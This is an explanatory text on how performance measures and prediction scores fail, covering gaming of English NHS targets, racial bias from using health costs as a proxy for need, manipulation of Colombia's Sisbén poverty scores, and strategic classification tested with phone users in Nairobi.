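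Staff increase each kind of effort until one more unit costs them as much as it brings:

$$t_1 + \tfrac12 t_2 = 6 + a, \qquad t_2 + \tfrac12 t_1 = 6.$$

With no reward, staff put 4 units of effort into each task. Each extra point of reward raises their effort on new appointments by 4/3 and lowers their effort on follow-ups by 2/3. Suppose each unit of effort on either task is worth 3 to patients. The last column below adds this value to the staff's satisfaction and subtracts the cost of their effort. It leaves out the reward, which only moves money from the employer to the staff.

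| Reward, new appointments | Reward, follow-ups | Effort on new appointments | Effort on follow-ups | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 54 |

A small reward for new appointments helps, even though follow-ups suffer. A reward of 3, the full worth of the work to patients, leaves everyone where they started, and a reward of 6 does serious harm while the measured task goes from strength to strength. In general, the best reward when only the first task can be measured is

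$$a^* = \frac{B_1 - c\,B_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-c^2)},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a unit of each task is worth to patients, $c$ is how strongly the tasks compete (0.5 here), $r$ is how much the staff dislike risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. Without noise this gives 1.5, as in the table. If follow-ups were worth more than twice as much as new appointments, the formula would turn negative, and the employer should not reward new appointments at all. Noise reduces the best reward further, since staff want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.

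In the model, weak incentives are best when the unmeasured task matters a lot and competes strongly for the same effort. In the extreme case, where every hour spent on one task is taken from the other, any reward for one leads the employee to abandon the other, so a flat salary is best if patients need both. If the employer can measure both tasks well, rewarding both works better than rewarding either one alone, as the last row of the table shows. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people. A poor second measure helps less. Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

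The eye clinic example is based on a real case. A parliamentary committee found that a major hospital had met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and this is probably an undercount.

### England and its neighbours

If targets direct effort as the model predicts, performance should have improved most on whatever counted most in the star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin give the number of English ambulance trusts, out of 31 or 32, that met each of four standards:

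| Standard | Weight in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

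The last figure in the third row isn't quite comparable with the others, because the government dropped that target for half of 2004–05, then brought back a stricter version for some of the calls. The pattern is still clear. The share of category A calls that the worst trust reached within eight minutes rose from 42% to 68%, while response times for less urgent calls stayed the same or got worse.

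Wales had the same eight-minute target for 2001 but no star ratings. When the Welsh ambulance service missed it, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too. Scotland, which set a later deadline, also stayed below 60%, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. England as a whole passed 75% in 2003. The gap was similar for planned hospital admissions. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

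This natural experiment has only four countries, so it can't rule out every other explanation. England also spent heavily on its health service in these years, and one international comparison credits the money along with the targets and tight management. But research that Bevan and Hamblin cite found that differences in overall funding don't explain the gap between the four countries. Auditors also found that the Welsh ambulance service spent more per head than rural English services and performed worse.

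They attribute the English results mainly to the fear of public shame. In an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, researchers published quality reports on some hospitals, sent private reports to the managers of others and gave the rest no report. The hospitals with public reports made by far the greatest effort to improve. Patients didn't switch hospitals, and the managers hadn't expected them to. The managers were worried about reputation. In England, reputations and jobs were both under threat, and the evidence can't separate the two effects.

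### How trusts gamed the targets

All the English figures came from organisations that could be ruined by bad results. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, became suspicious of the ambulance times and plotted each trust's responses by response time. Normally the number of responses falls unevenly as times get longer, with no particular change at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a gap straight after it.

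The inspectors tested whether such a gap was too large to be due to chance. They fitted a line to the number of calls reached at each point between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. In most of the trusts with a significant break, the recorded number fell outside the range expected 95% of the time. Staff had "corrected" times to under eight minutes in about a third of trusts. But a spike alone doesn't prove gaming. One trust had a spike at every whole minute because staff often rounded the times they entered by hand.

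The inspectors estimated that corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, against reported improvements of up to 20% since 1999, so falsified times are a poor explanation for most of the gain. Bevan and Hamblin are more worried about definitions. Trusts decided what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls they put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose a call's category according to whether an ambulance could get there in time, or changed it afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but a 2006 audit found that some trusts had been changing categories after the event. Trusts could also meet the target honestly but leave rural patients worse off, by moving ambulances from the countryside to towns, where more calls are within eight minutes' drive.

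Bevan and Hood report that some hospital departments brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left those ambulances unavailable for other calls. Others met a separate limit on waits for a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

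Patients' own accounts give some idea of how much this inflated the figures. For 2004–05 the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients' memories of their waits are inexact, but they suggest a real improvement that was smaller than the official one. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody could say how much of the reported progress was genuine, because no one audited the data systematically, and they suspect that ministers preferred not to know.

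### Measuring the effect from the cluster at four hours

Even a real fall in waiting times may not have helped patients, because a hurried doctor may miss something and a manager watching the clock may move a patient for no medical reason. Researchers can't compare places with and without the four-hour target, because it applied to all of England at once, or compare waits before and after it, because nobody had kept systematic records beforehand. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) instead uses *bunching*, a method economists developed to study taxpayers whose reported incomes cluster around tax thresholds. The method uses the parts of a distribution far from a limit to estimate what the part near it would look like without the limit.

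They had records of 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when the target stood at 95%. A very large number of patients left in the last few minutes before the four-hour mark. The researchers counted departures in ten-minute intervals and fitted a smooth curve:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=0}^{10}\beta_i\,w_j^{\,i} + \sum_{k=180}^{400}\gamma_k\,\mathbf{1}[w_j=k] + u_j.$$

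Here $c_j$ is the number of patients in interval $j$, $w_j$ is the end of that interval in minutes, and $u_j$ is the error. The first sum is the curve. The second gives each interval between 180 and 400 minutes its own term, so the target's effects there don't influence the curve's shape. The researchers picked 180 by eye, where the distribution starts to change sharply. They picked 400 so that the surplus of patients just before four hours matches the shortfall after it.

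The gap between the curve and the actual counts shows how much time the target saved. Patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, a reduction of 8%. Those who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner, as Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) calculate in an earlier version of the paper.

Deaths and admissions need another step, because patients who would have stayed longer are sicker on average. Bringing them forward raises the death rate among those who leave before four hours, even if the target has no effect on anyone's health. The researchers therefore work out what rate to expect from the change in the mix of patients alone:

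$$y_{\text{expected}} = \rho\,y_{\text{stayers}} + (1-\rho)\,y_{\text{movers}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of those patients who would have left before four hours anyway. In an invented example, 70 of every 100 patients would have left in time anyway and have a 2% risk of death, while the other 30 are movers with a 4% risk. The expected rate is then 2.6%. If the records show 2.2%, the target has lowered the risk by 0.4 percentage points, even though 2.2% is higher than the rate among the stayers.

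The real estimate was also a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in deaths within 30 days, or 14%. Deaths within a year fell by 3.1%, from a higher baseline. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in the first working paper, find that doctors ordered slightly more tests and admitted about 42.5% of the affected patients to a ward, compared with the 38% expected from the mix of patients. The extra admissions brought no measurable increase in procedures or days in hospital, so doctors probably made many of them just to stop the clock on the patient's waiting time. They still raised what the government paid hospitals by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year and brought no later costs, each extra year of life cost about $43,000, which is within or slightly above the range that British health officials usually accept.

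### Why shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths

The target shortened waits and increased admissions, so either change could have saved lives. To separate the two effects, Gruber and colleagues first compared 36 types of diagnosis. The target shortened waits most for the most dangerous conditions, and deaths fell most for them too, but admissions rose no more for them than for others. The researchers then compared days when the wards were full with days when they had space. On full days, doctors had less room to admit extra patients, but waits and deaths still fell by about as much as on other days. In the 2019 version, they add that most of the reduction in deaths came from conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

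Severe diagnoses differ from mild ones in many ways besides the length of the wait, so these comparisons don't rule out other explanations. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers say that the effects in this part of the analysis "are not causal", though they find the evidence strongly suggestive.

The 14% figure depends partly on the assumption that the target didn't affect patients who left before three hours. If staff neglected quick cases to speed up slow ones, the estimate of time saved is too high, and if they hurried everyone to be safe, it is too low. Gruber and colleagues found that having many patients near the four-hour mark delayed new arrivals with similar cases but not those likely to leave early, which supports the assumption.

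A stronger assumption is that the patients whom doctors moved forward were no healthier than those they left waiting past four hours. If doctors tended to pick healthier patients, deaths before the four-hour mark would look low even if the target saved nobody. The researchers checked this using age, sex and arrival by ambulance, and found only a small difference, in the share of women. But those three characteristics together explain only 6% of the variation in deaths. Although a low figure is normal for a rare event, doctors could still have chosen patients by signs of illness that weren't recorded in the data.

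The hospitals' recorded times appear more reliable than the ambulance times, some of which were corrected. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, risking fines they could have avoided by falsifying a few records. An analysis of the final digits of the recorded times suggests that staff miscoded fewer than 1% of them. Admissions and costs also jump at four hours, which false entries wouldn't cause. The same kind of cluster can therefore come from staff changing the record or from staff hurrying, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

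Finally, the estimate compares England with a hypothetical England whose hospitals had the same staff and computer systems but no special reason to care about the four-hour mark. It leaves out any benefits from the hiring and reorganisation that the target forced on hospitals, and any harm to patients elsewhere, such as those whose operations hospitals cancelled.

### Whether a gamed target has failed

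Evidence of gaming does not prove that a target has failed. Under the four-hour target, doctors admitted patients to stop the clock, which is gaming by any reasonable definition, yet on the best available estimate fewer patients died. At the eye clinic, the hospital met its target while patients went blind. The two cases differ in what happened to the patients, which neither set of waiting times would have revealed.

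The ambulance target falls somewhere in between. Most of the improvement in response times remains after the false times are discounted, but Bevan and Hamblin warn against assuming that it saved the lives promised. They wanted the ratings to include how often crews restarted a patient's heart, so that a trust whose times improved while its patients fared no better would have to explain why. Their proposal fits the multi-task model, which implies that both tasks should be measured.

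Bevan and Hood also argue that nobody will take a system seriously if nobody has a reason to game it. That seems right about the English ratings, but it is a reason to check the data, and the government did little checking. They proposed regular audits, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders in 2003, but its control-room staff changed the recorded times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

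## Health costs used as a measure of health need

A metric can fail even when nobody reacts to it. English hospital staff knew which waits the government counted, so they could hurry, rearrange their work or falsify a time. American hospitals and insurers use commercial prediction models to choose patients for extra care, and many of those patients don't know they have a score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the model to predict what each patient would cost, but hospitals read the result as a prediction of how much care the patient would need.

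### The programme and its score

The model helps hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, and nobody observes both. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most, and try to predict need instead, which is easier.

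The developers simplified the task further by training the model to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs are a year of insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically flags patients who score above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sends information to their doctors, who consider whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

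Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers can rarely see more of a commercial model than its output, but this team had the inputs, the scores and the label, and could link them to diagnoses and laboratory tests.

### Equal scores and unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and the gap in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference. These test results are useful because a count of conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often probably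 have more undiagnosed ones.

The comparison looks quite different for costs. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The usual name for this kind of agreement is *calibration*. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ is an outcome, a model is calibrated across the two groups when

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{white}],$$

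which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. The model roughly passes this test when $Y$ is cost and fails it when $Y$ is health.

Both results can hold because Black patients received less care for the same illness. Black patients in the sample generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Average costs don't show this gap. They were 12% higher for Black patients than for white patients, but Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions.

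Even insured patients may have no transport to the clinic or be unable to leave work, and poverty makes both more likely. Race may also affect care directly, through doctors' attitudes or patients' distrust. In one trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when the researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. The kinds of spending differed too, with less on surgery and specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

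### Why a better cost model would not help

Suppose two patients are competing for the last place in the programme. The numbers are invented.

| | Patient P | Patient Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of all the care the patient needs | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Share of that care the patient gets | 100% | 70% |
| Actual cost next year | $12,000 | $10,500 |
| Prediction of a rough cost model | $11,000 | $11,400 |
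| Prediction of a perfect cost model | $12,000 | $10,500 |

The rough model gives the place to Q, who is sicker, but only because its errors happen to favor Q. The perfect model gives it to P. More data of the same kind would bring the rough model closer to the perfect one, since each new patient like Q is another example of someone with five conditions who costs $10,500. Giving such patients extra weight in training, as Amsterdam tried with a welfare-fraud model, would only repeat the same examples.

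If $N$ is the cost of the care a patient needs and $a$ is the share the patient gets, the actual cost is $C = aN$. Since $N = C/a$, two patients with the same predicted cost can have very different needs. A patient with full access and a score of $10,500 needs $10,500 of care, while Q has the same score and needs $15,000. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because they still include last year's costs, which already reflect the difference in access.

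### How the choice of label changed the list

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff, one at a time, with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but no hospital could run the procedure, because it requires knowing patients' actual health in the year the model is meant to predict.

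A more realistic test was to train new models on the same hospital's data with different labels. None used race as an input. The researchers then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
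| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The three models' top groups account for similar amounts of cost and illness, and a developer could reasonably defend any of the models on that basis. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

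Doctors could have corrected for bias in the scores, since they decided on many of the enrolments. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from the same score brackets. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each bracket would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

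### Construct validity

Social scientists had tools for finding this kind of error long before anyone built the model. In their terms, a *construct* is something that matters but that nobody can observe directly, such as need or intelligence. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the construct in a meaningful and useful way. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from computer systems come from treating a construct and its measure as the same thing.

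Validity is different from reliability, which means getting similar results when the thing being measured hasn't changed. A New York teacher's value-added score was unreliable, going from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A patient's total medical costs are reliable, since two analysts who add up the same bills get the same total, but they can still be the wrong measure of health need.

Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach list seven ways to examine it. They apply several of them to cost as a measure of need, and the evidence from the hospital makes it possible to fill in the rest:

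| Check | What it asks | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Broadly, but it diverges from illness by race |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Yes, racial differences in care |
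| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not inputs? | Equal scores don't mean equal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | It shrinks a known gap in health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker patients lose places to healthier ones |

Cost easily passes the first check, which may be why it was used for so long. The convergent check can mislead if the other measures have the same flaw. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, and all ten could have done well while understating Black patients' needs.

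Jacobs and Wallach's evidence for the discriminant check is weaker than they suggest. They treat the fact that only 18% of the selected patients were Black as a warning sign. But Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so they were overrepresented among those selected. The 18% figure indicates a problem only when combined with data on how ill the patients were.

### Predicting A while hoping for B

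Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that the same mechanism operates well beyond health care. A model trained to predict a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it wherever the model is used. They consider this source of algorithmic bias harder to detect than others.

It helps to write down what such a model learns. Let $B$ be what the institution cares about, $A$ the label, and $X$ the inputs. With enough data, an accurate model's prediction approaches

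$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[B \mid X] + \mathbb{E}[A - B \mid X].$$

The last term is the average error in the label for people with inputs $X$. If the errors are pure noise, this term is zero and a larger dataset averages them out. If they depend on something that the inputs reveal, such as how often a person sees a doctor, the model learns to predict the error along with the true value. Much the same reason explains why extra years of data did not remove the lasting bias in teachers' value-added scores. The usual accuracy checks miss this error, as they do with the stroke label and with clicks used as a label for what users want.

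The stakes are higher in criminal justice. American courts use a score called COMPAS to assess whether a defendant will reoffend, which it defines as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of committing another offence, while police arrest half of all offenders in the first defendant's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's. Even with no false arrests, a model that predicted arrests perfectly would give the first defendant a risk of 20% and the second a risk of 10%.

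A well-known dispute about COMPAS did not address this problem. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the score was racially discriminatory because people with the same eventual outcome had received different predictions depending on race. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the score was calibrated. No score can satisfy both standards except in special cases, but both assume that the recorded outcome is correct. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that neither standard rules out a model that preserves bias already in the outcome. The remedy is also less obvious here than in the hospital, where researchers could compare costs with blood tests, because courts have no similar record of who committed the offences that police never discovered.

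### The case for cost

Cost was a reasonable label, as Obermeyer and colleagues say. Insurers already record it for every patient, and anyone with access to the bills can check the figure. Health has no single agreed measure. The programme also exists partly to save money, so the patients with the highest future costs might benefit from it most. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies have built similar models, so it is hard to blame the choice of label on commercial motives alone.

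The claim about savings is the weakest part of this defence. Care management programmes reduce costs mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget should therefore predict avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs identified 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model, and placed 50% more Black patients in its top group. Even the model trained on chronic conditions identified 18.2%, so on this measure the hospital would lose very little by ranking patients on health.

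Total cost is still the right label if a hospital wants to forecast its bills, but it is a mistake to use that forecast to ration care by need. Switching the label to chronic conditions would still leave the programme's first assumption, that the sickest patients benefit most. Some patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help, and a model that predicts chronic conditions can't identify them.

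### What changed afterwards

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were still working on a version for the company to sell, and the researchers hoped that other companies would follow.

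This kind of error became a legal matter in May 2024, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination in health programmes. One section covers tools that support decisions about patient care. Baker Donelson's *OCR Issues "Dear Colleagues" Letter Regarding AI in Medicine* says these include tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, whether or not they are automated. ADA News' *How can providers minimize discrimination in AI?* explains that hospitals and insurers must take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. That may be difficult for a hospital that buys a score without knowing what it was trained to predict.

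The duty took effect in May 2025. By then HHS had removed several online compliance guides and begun a large reorganisation, and the American College of Radiology found the department's enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling left the section on decision tools in place, and HHS confirmed in June in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the rule remains in force.

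No public audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether hospitals and insurers have stopped ranking patients by predicted cost. Recent research tends to return to the original case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a method for finding bias in the data before anyone builds a model. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) describes the audit that the developer and the hospital should have done together before they used the score, starting with what the label measures and for whom. It also recommends regularly comparing who enrols with who is ill, because a patient with a high enough score may still miss out if nobody reaches them by phone or speaks their language.

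## Poverty scores in Colombia and an app experiment in Kenya: people who respond to being scored

Patients can do little about a score nobody has told them about. But families in Colombia knew that a poverty score decided whether they got health insurance, and the local officials who produced the scores eventually learned exactly how the formula worked. They gamed the scores on a far larger scale than anything English hospital managers attempted. Researchers have since tested with phone users in Kenya whether a designer who expects people to react to a rule can write one that still works after they do.

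### Colombia's poverty index

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began compiling a Census of the Poor, better known as Sisbén. Staff went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about each family's members, housing, utilities, schooling and income. A formula weighted the answers and produced a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for more programmes, such as housing improvements and food for elderly people. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

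Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. In the early years they found nothing odd in the scores at the cutoff of 47, but the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections. Many people still thought that an interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could win favour by arranging more of them. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many families scored at or just below 47 and far fewer scored just above it, and this gap grew until 2003. In the published article, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later scores corrupt.

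They checked several innocent explanations. The questionnaire allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and these don't cluster below 47. The same formula gives a smooth distribution of scores when applied to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained by seeming poor. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but that wouldn't cause a sharp break in the scores at 47.

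### Who lowered the scores

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most of them matched. This suggests that whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. A few municipalities entered whole-number scores that the formula can't produce. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Families copying their neighbours' answers are very unlikely to have produced these records.

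About 415,000 people had answers that were suspiciously similar to somebody else's. Of these, 97% fell below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey. The cliff at the cutoff was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, though only in the six months before a vote. Colombian mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. This evidence suggests that local politicians and their staff were involved, but it doesn't rule out cheating by families. There were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview.

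Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores altered between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. That is a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7% of the national health and social security budget. The estimate is about seven times the number of people with suspicious answers, so most of it rests on less direct evidence. Some altered scores may also have done no harm, since the formula only approximated need. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating may have done some good if the extra beneficiaries were truly poor. If people qualified through political connections rather than need, they think the result was probably wasteful for society.

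### A game between the designer and the people scored

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a designer and a person whom the designer's rule will accept or reject. The designer moves first and publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The person starts with features $x$, the recorded facts that the rule uses, and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The person picks

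$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,[\,f(y) - c(x,y)\,].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person whom the rule would reject makes a change only if some way to get accepted costs less than 2. The designer wants the decision after the change to match the correct decision for the original features as often as possible.

Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right children to admit are those from homes with at least 100 books, that each extra book costs a family 0.05, and that parents will buy up to 39 books to get a place. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every home with 61 or more gets in. If it publishes a cutoff of 139, a home with 100 books buys 39 more and gets in, while a home with 99 would need 40 and gives up. The second cutoff admits exactly the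 right children, but it makes every family with 100 to 138 books buy more that nobody will read. The school's accuracy figures don't include that cost.

The stricter cutoff works because a book costs every family the same amount relative to what the place is worth to them. If that cost were 0.02 for wealthy families and 0.1 for poor ones, then with the cutoff at 139, a wealthy home with 40 books would get in and a poor home with 110 would not. No single cutoff can fix this, since the number of books would depend on wealth as well as on what the school wants to measure. A stricter cutoff would not have helped in Colombia either, because lowering a score from 80 took a clerk about as much effort as lowering one from 50.

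Even when the designer knows all the costs, the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost is a value for where the person ends up minus a value for where they started. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on real spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a model to simulate the spammers' responses. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little and the designer had the costs partly wrong.

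### Gaming and real improvement

In this game any change of features counts as gaming, because the correct decision depends on the features a person started with. A pupil who prepares for an entrance exam by learning the material would count as a mistake if the school then admitted her. That is clearly the wrong verdict, and a little algebra shows what separates the two cases. Suppose a rule adds $\beta$ points for each unit of some feature, and a person raises the feature by $d$ units. The score rises by $\beta d$. The outcome that the designer cares about rises by $\kappa d$, where $\kappa$ is the real effect of the feature on the outcome. The change therefore adds an error of

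$$(\beta - \kappa)\,d.$$

For unread books, $\kappa$ is zero, so the whole rise in the score is false. If $\kappa$ equals $\beta$, the score stays correct no matter how hard people try to raise it or why.

The same rule can reward both real improvement and manipulation. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named a higher loan limit among their top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts. A borrower who really saves becomes more able to repay. Another could present the same balance to the lender's model by borrowing money from a cousin, leaving it in the account for a week and giving it back.

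One remedy is to use only features that affect the outcome. The designer then has to discard every feature that predicts the outcome well but doesn't cause it, including those that would be hard to fake. The remedy hardly helps with a poverty index, because an honest way to lower a Sisbén score would be to become poorer. A family that responds to the incentive either deceives the interviewer or harms itself.

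### An experiment with phone users in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues keep the features that people can fake and measure how hard they are to fake. They studied *digital credit*, small loans that phone apps offer based on how applicants use their phones. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that made payments instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who let the app record the times of their calls and texts, but not the contents, for about 16 weeks. A survey at enrolment recorded their incomes and other characteristics.

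In some weeks participants received no incentive, which showed their ordinary behaviour. In others the app paid a randomly chosen reward for one action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. An extra US cent per text led participants to send about 24 more texts in the week, whereas an extra cent for each person called during working hours increased the number of people called by only half a person. Participants could change their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones, and simple totals more easily than complicated measures such as the variation in call length. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

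The researchers put these costs into the rule itself. Take one behaviour with a natural level $x$, a reward of $\beta$ cents per action and a cost parameter $\alpha$. If the cost of moving away from the natural level grows with the square of the distance, the person's best choice is

$$x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

An ordinary regression picks the $\beta$ that best fits $x$. The strategy-robust version picks the $\beta$ that best fits $x^*$, the behaviour it will itself bring about. The two methods produced these rules for guessing who had a high income:

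| Behaviour | Cost parameter α | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts from 6pm to 10pm | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The ordinary rule gives people a reason to send about 11 fewer texts a week ($0.395/0.035$), while the predicted change in calls is just one. The robust rule therefore keeps most of the weight on calls and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters.

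In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom it classified as, for example, high earners. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned the ordinary or the robust rule, and either kept it secret or disclosed it. With disclosure, participants saw the weights and could use a calculator to work out what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity:

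| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Paid, rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Paid, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

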